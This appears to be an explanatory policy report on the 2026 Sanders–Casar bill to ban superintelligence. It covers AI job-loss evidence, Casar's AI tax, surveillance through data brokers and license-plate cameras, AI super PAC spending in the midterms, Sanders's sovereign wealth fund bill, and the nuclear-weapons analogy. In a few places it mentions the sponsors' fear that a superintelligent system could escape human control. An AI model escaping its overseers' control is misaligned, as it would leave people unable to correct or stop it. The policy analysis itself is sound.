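Casar made his fullest case on jobs in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), a May column for The American Prospect. He wrote that the head of Anthropic predicts unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression within five years. Common Dreams (2026) reported that on September 6, three days after announcing the ban, Casar told the media company MeidasTouch that "going toward 10%, 20% unemployment" to make a few people super rich was "completely dystopic". He gave no source for those figures, but they match a range that Dario Amodei gave Axios in 2025.

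| What the sponsors said | Probable origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Depression-level unemployment within five years (Casar, May 2026); 10% or 20% unemployment (Casar, September 2026) | Amodei, May 2025: 10–20% within one to five years | His judgment of how fast AI was improving |
| Within ten years, people won't be needed "for most things" (Casar, May 2026) | Bill Gates, February 2025, on a late-night comedy show | His own expectation |
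| AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs (Sanders, September 2026) | Sanders's committee staff, October 2025: nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years | ChatGPT's assessment of job descriptions |

Amodei had said that AI *could* push unemployment that high. Casar's column said that it would, although his office went back to "could" in August. The comparison with the Depression also fits only the top of Amodei's range. US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, but it has reached 10% three times since 1980, in 1982, 2009 and 2020. The bottom of the range would be a severe recession of a kind many living Americans remember.

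Sanders's number has the weakest basis. His staff asked ChatGPT to estimate, using a federal database of occupations, how much of each job AI and automation could take over. The result is a guess about what machines could do, and employers may adopt them slowly or not at all. In *What We Need to Ask Ourselves About AI* (2026), an April piece for The Nation, Sanders attributed the warning of "massive job loss" to economists instead.

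A count of lost jobs can also sound worse than it is. American employers already lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, and most of them find other work. A hundred million lost jobs over a decade would average 10 million a year, half that number. The damage would depend on whether AI left other jobs for displaced workers, which a count of lost jobs doesn't measure.

### What payroll records show

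The best-known evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs concerns young workers. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with those in which it can't. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

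Interest rates were also rising in late 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The economists tried to rule out these causes by comparing workers within the same firm and by excluding technology firms, and the drop remained. That makes AI a plausible cause, but the study was not an experiment, so something else could still explain part of the drop.

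Two other studies from 2025 found that AI had little or no effect on the labor market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, then linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbots had made almost no difference to either, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than a percent or two. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of occupations across the whole American labor market had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than when computers and the internet arrived.

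These results are compatible with the Stanford one. If young workers in the most exposed occupations make up about 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment removes about 0.25% of all jobs. A loss of that size would hardly show in national figures, though it would matter a good deal to people leaving college.

All three studies are mostly about chatbots, and AI agents have improved a lot since then. An employee who saves half an hour with a chatbot still has a job to do, but an agent that works unattended for hours can finish whole assignments. The Danish result therefore offers little reassurance about 2027, and for the same reason, nobody can extrapolate from the Stanford result to 20% unemployment.

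Casar also pointed to layoffs. The software company Intuit cited AI when it dismissed thousands of people in the week of his column, and in August his office mentioned cuts at technology companies, law firms and banks. An employer's claim that AI caused layoffs is weak evidence, because investors would rather hear about automation than about falling sales. Casar partly conceded this when he wrote that the companies planned mass layoffs "regardless of whether AI is yet good enough to replace workers".

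By May some executives had begun to say that AI would not cause mass job loss after all. Casar suspected that they had noticed how unpopular their earlier message was, but he also hoped they were right. He would rather prepare for a crisis that never comes than be unprepared for one that does. This is an argument for insurance, so it holds as long as the forecasts are possible, even if they turn out to be inaccurate. It works particularly well for a program that can grow or shrink with the number of people out of work.

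### Casar's tax on AI

Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 7 with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs, according to his office's announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

Each company would owe tax on its revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens it sells, whichever is larger. Tokens are the small units of text that AI companies use to measure usage and charge their biggest customers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to tax, so a company that runs one to reduce its workforce costs would pay instead. The tax rate would rise if unemployment did. The tax would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions and others to build housing, modernize infrastructure,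 and provide child care and elder care.

Casar's main economic argument is that the current system rewards automation. An employer who pays someone $60,000 a year also owes about $4,600 in payroll tax, but owes none if software does the job. Casar calls this "functionally a tax break" and would tax AI to reduce it.

That might change an employer's decision when the costs are close, but in many cases they would not be. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, on his Senate website, Sanders asked why any business would hire a person if AI and robots could cut its labor costs by 80 to 90%. At the lower figure, AI would do the $60,000 job for $12,000, and it would take a tax of about 400% on the AI to make the two cost the same. A 10% tax would leave the decision unchanged and raise $1,200, one-fiftieth of the lost wage.

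So the cheaper AI gets, the less a tax on its sales can replace. The bill would also tax AI that displaces nobody, which helps, but Casar's stated goal is to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. If Sanders is right about the savings, meeting that goal could require a very high tax rate, and the announcement didn't include one.

Tying the tax rate to unemployment also has a drawback. Unemployment rises in ordinary recessions, so AI companies would pay more for layoffs they didn't cause. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said the tax would raise little if Silicon Valley turned out to be wrong about replacing millions of jobs. That isn't quite right, because the bill would also tax AI that helps people work without replacing them, and companies could sell a great deal of it.

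Casar rejects **basic income** as a remedy, although he told MeidasTouch that "everybody getting a little bit of money could be a good thing" and had no objection to shorter working hours. He argues that the sums on offer are small, and that most Americans want to work and have plenty to do in caring for old people, teaching children and repairing infrastructure. A larger payment would address only the first objection. He thinks retraining would help too, but compares offering it alone during mass unemployment to giving "swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic".

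His model is the Works Progress Administration (WPA) of the 1930s. At its peak in 1938, the WPA employed about 3.3 million people, or about 6% of the labor force, which would be about 10 million people today. A program of that size could roughly absorb a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10%, but it would be about 17 million jobs short if unemployment reached 20%.

### How AI makes bulk data cheaper to search

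Computers have long been able to find every message containing a particular word or phone number, but a person had to read the message to learn what it meant. Language models remove most of that work. They can transcribe a call, translate it, summarize it, and match a nickname in one record to a full name in another. An official can then ask a question in ordinary English, such as which residents of a town have criticized the police and where they were last Tuesday.

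AI models can process text at a far lower cost than human readers. Suppose a million people each write 1,000 words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take more than 8,000 full-time staff. An AI model could process the same billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens, for about $130 a day at ten cents per million tokens, a price already available for some small models in 2025.

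A model that reads cheaply may not read accurately. If 100 of those million people were planning violence, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false suspects. A government would need to bring back staff to check each one carefully, and without those checks it would harm many innocent people.

To illustrate the danger, Sanders wrote in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, had predicted an AI-powered surveillance state in which citizens behave well because they are constantly recorded. "Surveillance state" is Sanders's term. Ellison was describing a system he liked, in which AI would also watch the police, and he thought better behavior would be a benefit. His remark shows that a powerful supplier finds the idea attractive, but not that any government has adopted it.

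### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Casar had a better example in February 2026, when reports emerged that the Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on the department's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic surveillance or certain autonomous weapons. According to *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay in the magazine Dispatches, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a threat to the national security supply chain on February 27 and barred it, along with businesses that used its products, from government contracts.

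In *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*, a statement on the Congressional Progressive Caucus website, Casar said that the administration "wants to use A.I. to spy on Americans without a warrant". The dispute does not quite prove that, since the government may have fought the restriction because it planned to do what was forbidden or because it didn't want a supplier telling it what it may do. But it was willing to punish a major supplier over the restriction, so Casar had reason for concern.

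He urged Anthropic to stand firm and other companies to refuse as well, but said such questions were "too important to be left to private companies alone". This is his strongest point about surveillance, because Anthropic's refusal protected people only from surveillance that used Anthropic's models, and a competitor could have accepted the terms the next day. A law would bind the government whichever company it bought from.

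### Data brokers and license plate cameras

The government can also buy the data from brokers, which collect personal information from apps and other sources. This offers a way around a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that investigators generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. According to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*, FBI Director Kash Patel told senators in March that the bureau does "purchase commercially available information", and that it does so lawfully and with valuable results. In his answer, he did not say whether the purchases included location data.

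Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, have proposed requiring a warrant for such purchases, partly because of what AI can do with so much private data. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defends the practice, arguing that the FBI should be able to use what is commercially available, according to the campaign group Ban the Cams' *FBI is buying data that can be used to track people* (2026). That argument was stronger when reading the data took more work. The FBI can use location records to find out who attended a meeting, which is a greater threat to liberty than a private buyer using them to choose where to open a shop.

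Casar wants to close this "data broker loophole". He told Semafor that people should not lose their freedoms because of AI development (*Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*, 2026). He would also refuse to renew certain warrantless surveillance powers unless Congress reformed them, and he hoped conservatives who care about civil liberties would join him.

His most recent example involves license plate cameras. On May 14, the FBI asked companies to bid for a contract to supply "near real time" plate data from across the United States, according to beSpacific's *FBI seeks US-wide access to license plate cameras*. 404 Media's *The FBI Wants to Buy Nationwide Access to License Plate Readers* reported that the bureau could probably use the data to track vehicles, and therefore people, without a warrant. The privacy group EPIC put the budget at $36 million.

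Much of the network already exists. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, operates more than 80,000 AI-powered cameras in 49 states, according to EPIC. In August Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who is investigating the company, put the number at more than 120,000 in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Casar and Representative Shontel Brown wrote to Patel on October 2. Casar wrote that direct FBI access "raises the risk of substantial abuses of Americans' data" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *House Democrat presses FBI on license plate readers*). The two asked what safeguards the FBI would adopt and whether it would share the data with immigration agencies, and requested answers by October 16.

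Local experience suggests that safeguards can be incomplete. Cleveland Heights, Ohio, restricted access to its Flock cameras this year. In May and June, after the change, 134 law enforcement agencies searched its network more than 132,000 times, according to city records that a local activist group cited in Allard (2026), *Northeast Ohio Flock fight reaches Congress*. It is unclear from the total how many searches were improper. Ohio's attorney general, Andy Wilson, calls the cameras valuable and misuse "rare", and would make misuse a crime. Enforcing that law would require someone to notice the misuse, which is hard among 132,000 searches.

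In July, Representative Tim Burchett, a Republican, filed a bill that would address this surveillance more directly by stopping federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing license plate readers. The bill would also cover facial recognition and require agencies to delete any such data within 30 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant*. A ban on superintelligence would leave these cameras working, because reading a license plate does not require superintelligence.

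### What a ban and a pause would add

In an interview with Goodman (2026), *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, the technology journalist Paris Marx said that "science fiction and delusion" were distracting people from the real harms of AI. This is a little unfair to Casar, who had introduced the jobs bill before the superintelligence bill and was pursuing the FBI at the same time. But Marx correctly implies that the other measures would do most to address those harms.

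The sponsors' best reply on jobs is that banning superintelligence would prevent a kind of unemployment that Casar's other bill could not repair. When a machine takes over one kind of work, people have usually moved to work that machines do badly, and a superintelligent system would leave little of that. Retraining would achieve little, and AI could do even the jobs in Casar's new WPA more cheaply. The ban would not prevent unemployment of 10% or even 20%, which less capable AI could cause.

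The precursor rule might also outlaw some of the AI that now competes with workers, if Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) is right that the rule covers models already in use. Any protection for jobs would be accidental, since a programmer would be protected only if the AI replacing them could also hack, and an illustrator replaced by an AI that can only draw would get no protection.

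The pause would mainly give workers and Congress more time to prepare. Casar has said that if his tax slowed the adoption of AI, this would be "a feature as much as a bug", because delayed layoffs give workers longer to adapt. The same reasoning supports the pause. Employers could still automate whatever today's models can do, but without new advanced models, the range of threatened jobs would grow more slowly, and Congress could set up a jobs program before it was desperately needed. The pause would only partly delay layoffs, since developers could keep improving models below its computing threshold, and many companies have barely begun to use the models they already have.

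Any protection against surveillance would depend on the rules that ended the pause. On September 23 Casar's office described its purpose as "rigorous federal testing and oversight to ensure AI does not harm humanity". A regulator could read "harm" broadly and refuse a charter to any company that sold tools for mass surveillance. But the Department of Artificial Intelligence would belong to the executive branch, and its board of experts could only advise. In February that branch punished a company for refusing to allow domestic surveillance. The power to grant and withhold charters would give a president who wanted the same thing more control over AI companies than a procurement ban would, unless Congress also wrote limits on surveillance into law.

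## “AI oligarchs”: ownership, political money and public opinion

The bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to the September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders had complained about the power of oligarchs long before he took up AI. In 2025 he told crowds of thousands that an "oligarchy", a small group of very rich people, dominates American business and politics. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* called his AI campaign a natural outgrowth of those speeches, because Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg feature in both.

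### Who the oligarchs are

Sanders does not always name the same people. In an April piece for The Nation, he named Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison of Oracle. In a June New York Times column, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he named Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The Senate summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls the eight richest Americans "all AI oligarchs" and puts their combined wealth at more than $2.9 trillion, more than the bottom 59% of American households own.

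Casar usually says "AI billionaires". Common Dreams reported that on September 6 he compared them to Gilded Age robber barons, who he said tried to "capture the government, buy the presidency" until people fought back.

These lists mix very wealthy people with people who run the leading AI companies. Wealth alone doesn't show who controls a company, but voting rights give the sponsors good evidence of control for some of the people listed. In 2025 Zuckerberg held about 60% of the votes at Meta with a much smaller share of its stock, because his shares carry extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind.

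OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description less well. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board, and Altman received no shares. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no stock has the power to elect most of the directors. But such arrangements can fail under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Sanders is broadly right that very few people make the main decisions, although not all of them do so through ownership.

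### Why ownership matters to the argument

The sponsors argue that the owners of advanced AI would collect most of the gains while everyone shared the risks. This is straightforward for unemployment, since shareholders profit from the same automation that eliminates other people's jobs, but less obvious for human extinction, because the owners would die too.

The argument still holds in that case because of competition. An owner who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway would give up the profits by stopping, and would be only slightly safer. He may therefore continue even though he would prefer that nobody did. People with no financial stake face the same danger without the reward, so they have reason to want a say.

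The objection to AI oligarchs is about who may decide, and it is separate from the claim that the technology is dangerous. Sanders separated the two in The Nation, where he listed an unaccountable oligarchy first and the loss of human control last among seven dangers. If voters chose to build superintelligence in a government laboratory, the objection to oligarchs would no longer apply, but the system might still escape. The ban in Sanders and Casar's summary covers any "person or entity", with no stated exception for a publicly owned laboratory, so justifying it requires the claim that the technology is dangerous whoever owns it.

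### What AI groups spent on the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that super PACs devoted to AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The figure comes from a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The $250 million often given in headlines includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, as White (2026) explained in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

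Most of the AI money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

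Sataua's figures show how the networks did in some of the most closely watched races:

| Race | Network and side | Spending | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million | Won |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Lost |
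| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Won |

The campaign against Bores is the clearest example of what Sanders and Casar fear, because donors tied to the AI industry spent millions to defeat a lawmaker who had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. But the side that wanted stricter rules spent nearly twice as much and lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

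The networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his investigation, adds that that network had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and had $34 million on hand at its last report. Observers told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked their products and data centers. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won.

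Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished the elections with just over $20 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Democrats won control of Congress that night, helped by anger about data centers, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Many of those Republicans might have lost anyway, so their losses don't prove that the money was useless.

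Political money can also influence lawmakers who never face an attack. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, told The New Republic that more Democrats didn't speak out because the industry had made it known that "they're coming after you". Nobody knows how many bills lawmakers have decided not to write for this reason. The threat is credible partly because the industry can afford to spend far more. Sanders's office values a 50% stake in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, so $79 million is less than a thousandth of 1% of their total value.

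Some of the spending is also hard to trace. Sledge found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that this hid which consultants and advertisers the network was paying. Leading the Future has said its methods are legal, and the commission didn't have enough members to act on the complaint.

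The elections are much stronger evidence for the sponsors' claim that AI owners try to buy influence than for any claim that they reliably get it. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reported that billionaires outside the AI networks had also lost expensive races, including Musk, whose candidate lost in Texas. Sanders could answer that owners decide what their companies train next whether or not they win elections.

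### The sovereign wealth fund bill

Sanders's main proposal for giving the public that power came in June, three months before the proposed ban. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would take half the stock of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI and related businesses. Those businesses include data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics, as well as AI models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Companies such as Google's owner would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses.

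The government would pay nothing for the shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a center-right think tank, explains how the transfer would work. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, which would then own 100 of 200. Existing owners would keep their shares, but their percentage of the company would be halved. The company would do this for each class of stock, so a founder with 60% of the votes would end up with 30% and the public with 50%.

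An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would have to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which would depend on each company's voting rules. Sanders described the plan in his column as "equal representation" on company boards, but the bill does not guarantee exactly half the seats.

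The fund would also provide direct payments and finance public services. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Private shareholders would be entitled to the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

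### Owning the companies and stopping them

Sanders presented ownership as a way to stop harmful projects. He said the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no". In his office's June announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he said that Americans must be able to "slow it down". The bill gives company directors some freedom to do so by instructing them to promote public safety, worker welfare and other goals even when this costs the company money, and by protecting them from shareholder lawsuits for doing so.

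Half the votes would still be an awkward tool for stopping superintelligence. They could block a new proposal, but if a board split evenly on cancelling an existing project, the managers could continue it. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct. A joint halt at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might well break that rule, while a halt at only one would let the others continue. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when all the public directors share the same goals, so the directors might reach the same decision separately. A law that binds every company, such as the September bill, avoids the problem.

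The public would also have a financial reason not to stop. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the writer Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier warned in The Guardian that a government with a stake in AI companies would want those companies to grow. It would be tempted, they argued, to loosen regulation and encourage people to adopt AI even where it was irresponsible. They wrote that Norway owns large stakes in oil companies through its wealth fund, and that dependence on those companies has discouraged climate action.

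The conflict with the September bill is especially direct because the pause and the fund use the same computing threshold. The public would own a half stake in the companies whose most advanced work the pause would halt. If investors valued those companies mainly for their future models, share prices could fall sharply. If they fell by half, the annual payment would drop from about $1,000 to $500, a loss voters would notice.

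The two bills are still compatible if Congress keeps the ban fixed and uses the fund to share profits from whatever AI remains legal. AI that writes software or designs medicines could make a lot of money without being superintelligent. But Sanders would have to accept a smaller fund than he advertised, and Congress would have to resist lifting the ban to enlarge the fund. Nathan Sanders and Schneier would avoid this temptation by taxing AI companies instead and building publicly run AI models to compete with them. Switzerland already has such a model, Apertus, although it is much less capable than the leading commercial ones.

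On the left, Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argued that the case for a public stake of more than half was stronger than most people realise. Full public ownership would remove private shareholders but increase the government's own interest in growth.

### What the polls measure

Casar told MS NOW in August that more than 75% of Americans want "sensible AI regulations", according to Common Dreams. Polls support him. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of adults, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly.

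Public opinion in 2026 was unfriendly to AI. An AP-NORC poll reported by Wright in October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly. In a Quinnipiac poll that Sanders cited in the spring, 55% of respondents, including a majority of Republicans, expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, while 34% expected more good.

None of these questions is about banning superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might support the pause, but might also be satisfied with safety tests or fewer data centers. Stan also reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 November ballot measures, but a resident can vote against a data center because of its noise or electricity use and have no opinion about superintelligence.

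The Future of Life Institute asked a more relevant question in a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In that survey, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it had an interest in the result. The 64% also combines support for temporary and permanent prohibitions, and only a permanent one matches the bill.

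Voters' dislike of AI money may be easier to use in a campaign. Data for Progress polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa, and about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. A rival super PAC that wants tougher regulation paid for the poll. The result helps explain why Casar wants Democrats to refuse the money, but voters who dislike a candidate's donors can still oppose a ban on superintelligence.

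### Executives who asked for rules

Several of the "oligarchs" were asking the government to act, although the word suggests owners who resist all control. Wright reported that Altman and Amodei had urged Congress to impose safety rules, and that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown until such rules existed. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

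President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. This complicates the argument that the public should decide, since the elected president was resisting rules that some of the supposed oligarchs wanted. Sanders and Casar would probably reply that winning an election doesn't settle every later question, and that Congress also represents the public. Casar's comparison with the robber barons implies a harsher answer, that rich donors have too much influence over the presidency.

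They have a more specific answer to each executive. Altman asked for regulation while Brockman, his company's president, was one of the largest donors to a network that opposed strict state laws. Brockman and his wife later decided not to give the network the $50 million they had promised, Wright reported, but it had already spent heavily against Bores. Musk's plan for rival companies to review each other's models would leave most decisions with those companies.

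Amodei is the hardest case for the sponsors because he and Anthropic spent money supporting stronger safeguards. The sponsors could reply that safety policy should not depend on which billionaire has better intentions. That is a fair point about power, but they would have to give up the simpler claim that all AI owners want the government to leave them alone.

### Zuckerberg's alternative

In his 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg offered a different answer to concentrated power: giving everyone a superintelligent assistant to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a future in which a central system does all the valuable work and people live on handouts from its output. Casar's criticism of basic income shows that he dislikes that future too.

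Wide distribution could give ordinary people abilities that only companies and governments have now, but it would do much less to give them control. Meta would still train the assistant, own most of the computers it ran on and decide when to change it, and Zuckerberg would still have most of Meta's shareholder votes. Releasing the model for anyone to run would weaken Meta's control but make the model nearly impossible to recall. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

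Sanders and Casar would object even if Meta gave up control completely. They believe that nobody could control a superintelligent system, so giving one to every person would multiply the danger. Zuckerberg's plan would address their complaint about oligarchs only if people could in fact control such systems.

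## The comparison with nuclear weapons and the objections to a ban

Governments license or inspect most dangerous technologies and ban very few. Even if Sanders and Casar are right about the danger, they have to explain why Congress should ban superintelligence rather than regulate it like aircraft or nuclear reactors, which companies may build if they follow strict rules. Casar answers that superintelligence belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons.

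### Casar's comparison

His fullest explanation is in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, an excerpt from a television interview. During the Cold War, he said, the United States outlawed private development of nuclear arms at home and pursued "aggressive diplomacy with allies and adversaries" abroad. His bill would do the same for superintelligence, and its export controls would stop the necessary hardware, technology and knowledge from leaving the country. He called the international goal "nonproliferation", the usual word for preventing the spread of weapons, in another interview, Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pursue International Agreements*.

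Casar added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were "on the record" saying AI could be as dangerous as pandemics, biochemical weapons and nuclear weapons. He was probably thinking of a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which both men signed. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can agree that the danger is that serious without wanting a ban.

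### The penalties in nuclear law

Casar also said the bill's penalties were "directly modeled" on American nuclear law. Under that law, he said, a person who illegally develops a nuclear weapon faces up to 20 years in prison and a company faces the corporate death penalty. Sanders's office had said only that the penalties were "similar". The Atomic Energy Act, the main federal law on the subject, differs from the bill in several ways.

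| | Making an atomic weapon, under the Atomic Energy Act | Violating the ban, under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prison term | At least 25 years, and up to life | Up to 20 years |
| State of mind | The person knew what they were taking part in | Intentional or reckless |
| Penalty for a company | Fines and loss of licenses | Forced dissolution |

Some related laws have a 20-year maximum, such as the one against helping a foreign terrorist group's nuclear weapons program. "Similar" is therefore fair, but "directly modeled" is wrong for the central crime, building a bomb. The corporate death penalty seems to be the sponsors' own addition. Its nearest equivalent is a federal sentencing guideline under which judges set a fine high enough to take all the assets of a company that operated mainly for criminal purposes, which would not describe OpenAI or Google.

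The difference in the required state of mind probably matters more than the difference in prison terms. A developer may learn only after training that a model can hack, whereas nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident. The bill punishes deliberate offenders less severely than nuclear law does, but it could imprison people whom an equivalent nuclear law would not cover.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

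Casar's comparison justifies acting before anyone is hurt. Punishing people after a nuclear explosion would be too late, so the law forbids them to have nuclear weapons. If a superintelligent system could kill on the same scale, Congress would have the same reason to forbid building one. The Cold War also shows that enemies can agree to limit weapons. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles, and each side let the other's inspectors in to verify this.

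But neither country gave up nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act forbids private bombs but authorises the government to make its own, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five countries as nuclear powers. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, which most people would call a success. By the sponsors' reasoning, a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster, so their ban would have to work perfectly.

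Biological weapons, which Casar mentioned only in passing, are a closer precedent because governments agreed that nobody should have them. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for nearly two decades.

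**Inspecting AI** would be harder than inspecting nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment, which is below 5% in most reactor fuel and generally about 90% in weapons. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Few companies can make one, and the largest data centers are visible from space. But a chip does the same kind of arithmetic to train a legal system as an illegal one, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were running.

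The bill's computing threshold adds to the difficulty. An H100, the standard training chip of 2023, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. About 3,000 of them could reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over three months, using roughly four megawatts of electricity. The largest AI data centers use hundreds of megawatts, so satellites might find a project at the industry's frontier but could easily miss one just above the legal limit. Once training ends, the model is a file that can be copied to a portable drive, which has room for a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) stored at one byte each.

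**Civilian uses** also complicate the comparison. Gizmodo wrote that Sanders wanted superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium", but licensed American companies may own enriched uranium, and power stations run on it. That is closer to how the bill would treat advanced AI after the pause, when companies with a federal charter could build it. On a call with reporters on September 23, Sanders compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster, according to Roll Call. After that power station accident, most countries with nuclear power adopted stricter safety rules and kept their reactors.

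The last important difference is who builds the technology. Governments created nuclear weapons in secret, so outlawing private bombs hurt no existing business. Private companies build the most advanced AI, partly from published research, and they have customers and shareholders who would lose money under a ban. In one way this makes the sponsors' task easier, because Congress can stop a company by passing a law and doesn't have to persuade an army to give up a weapon it already has.

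### AI already in use

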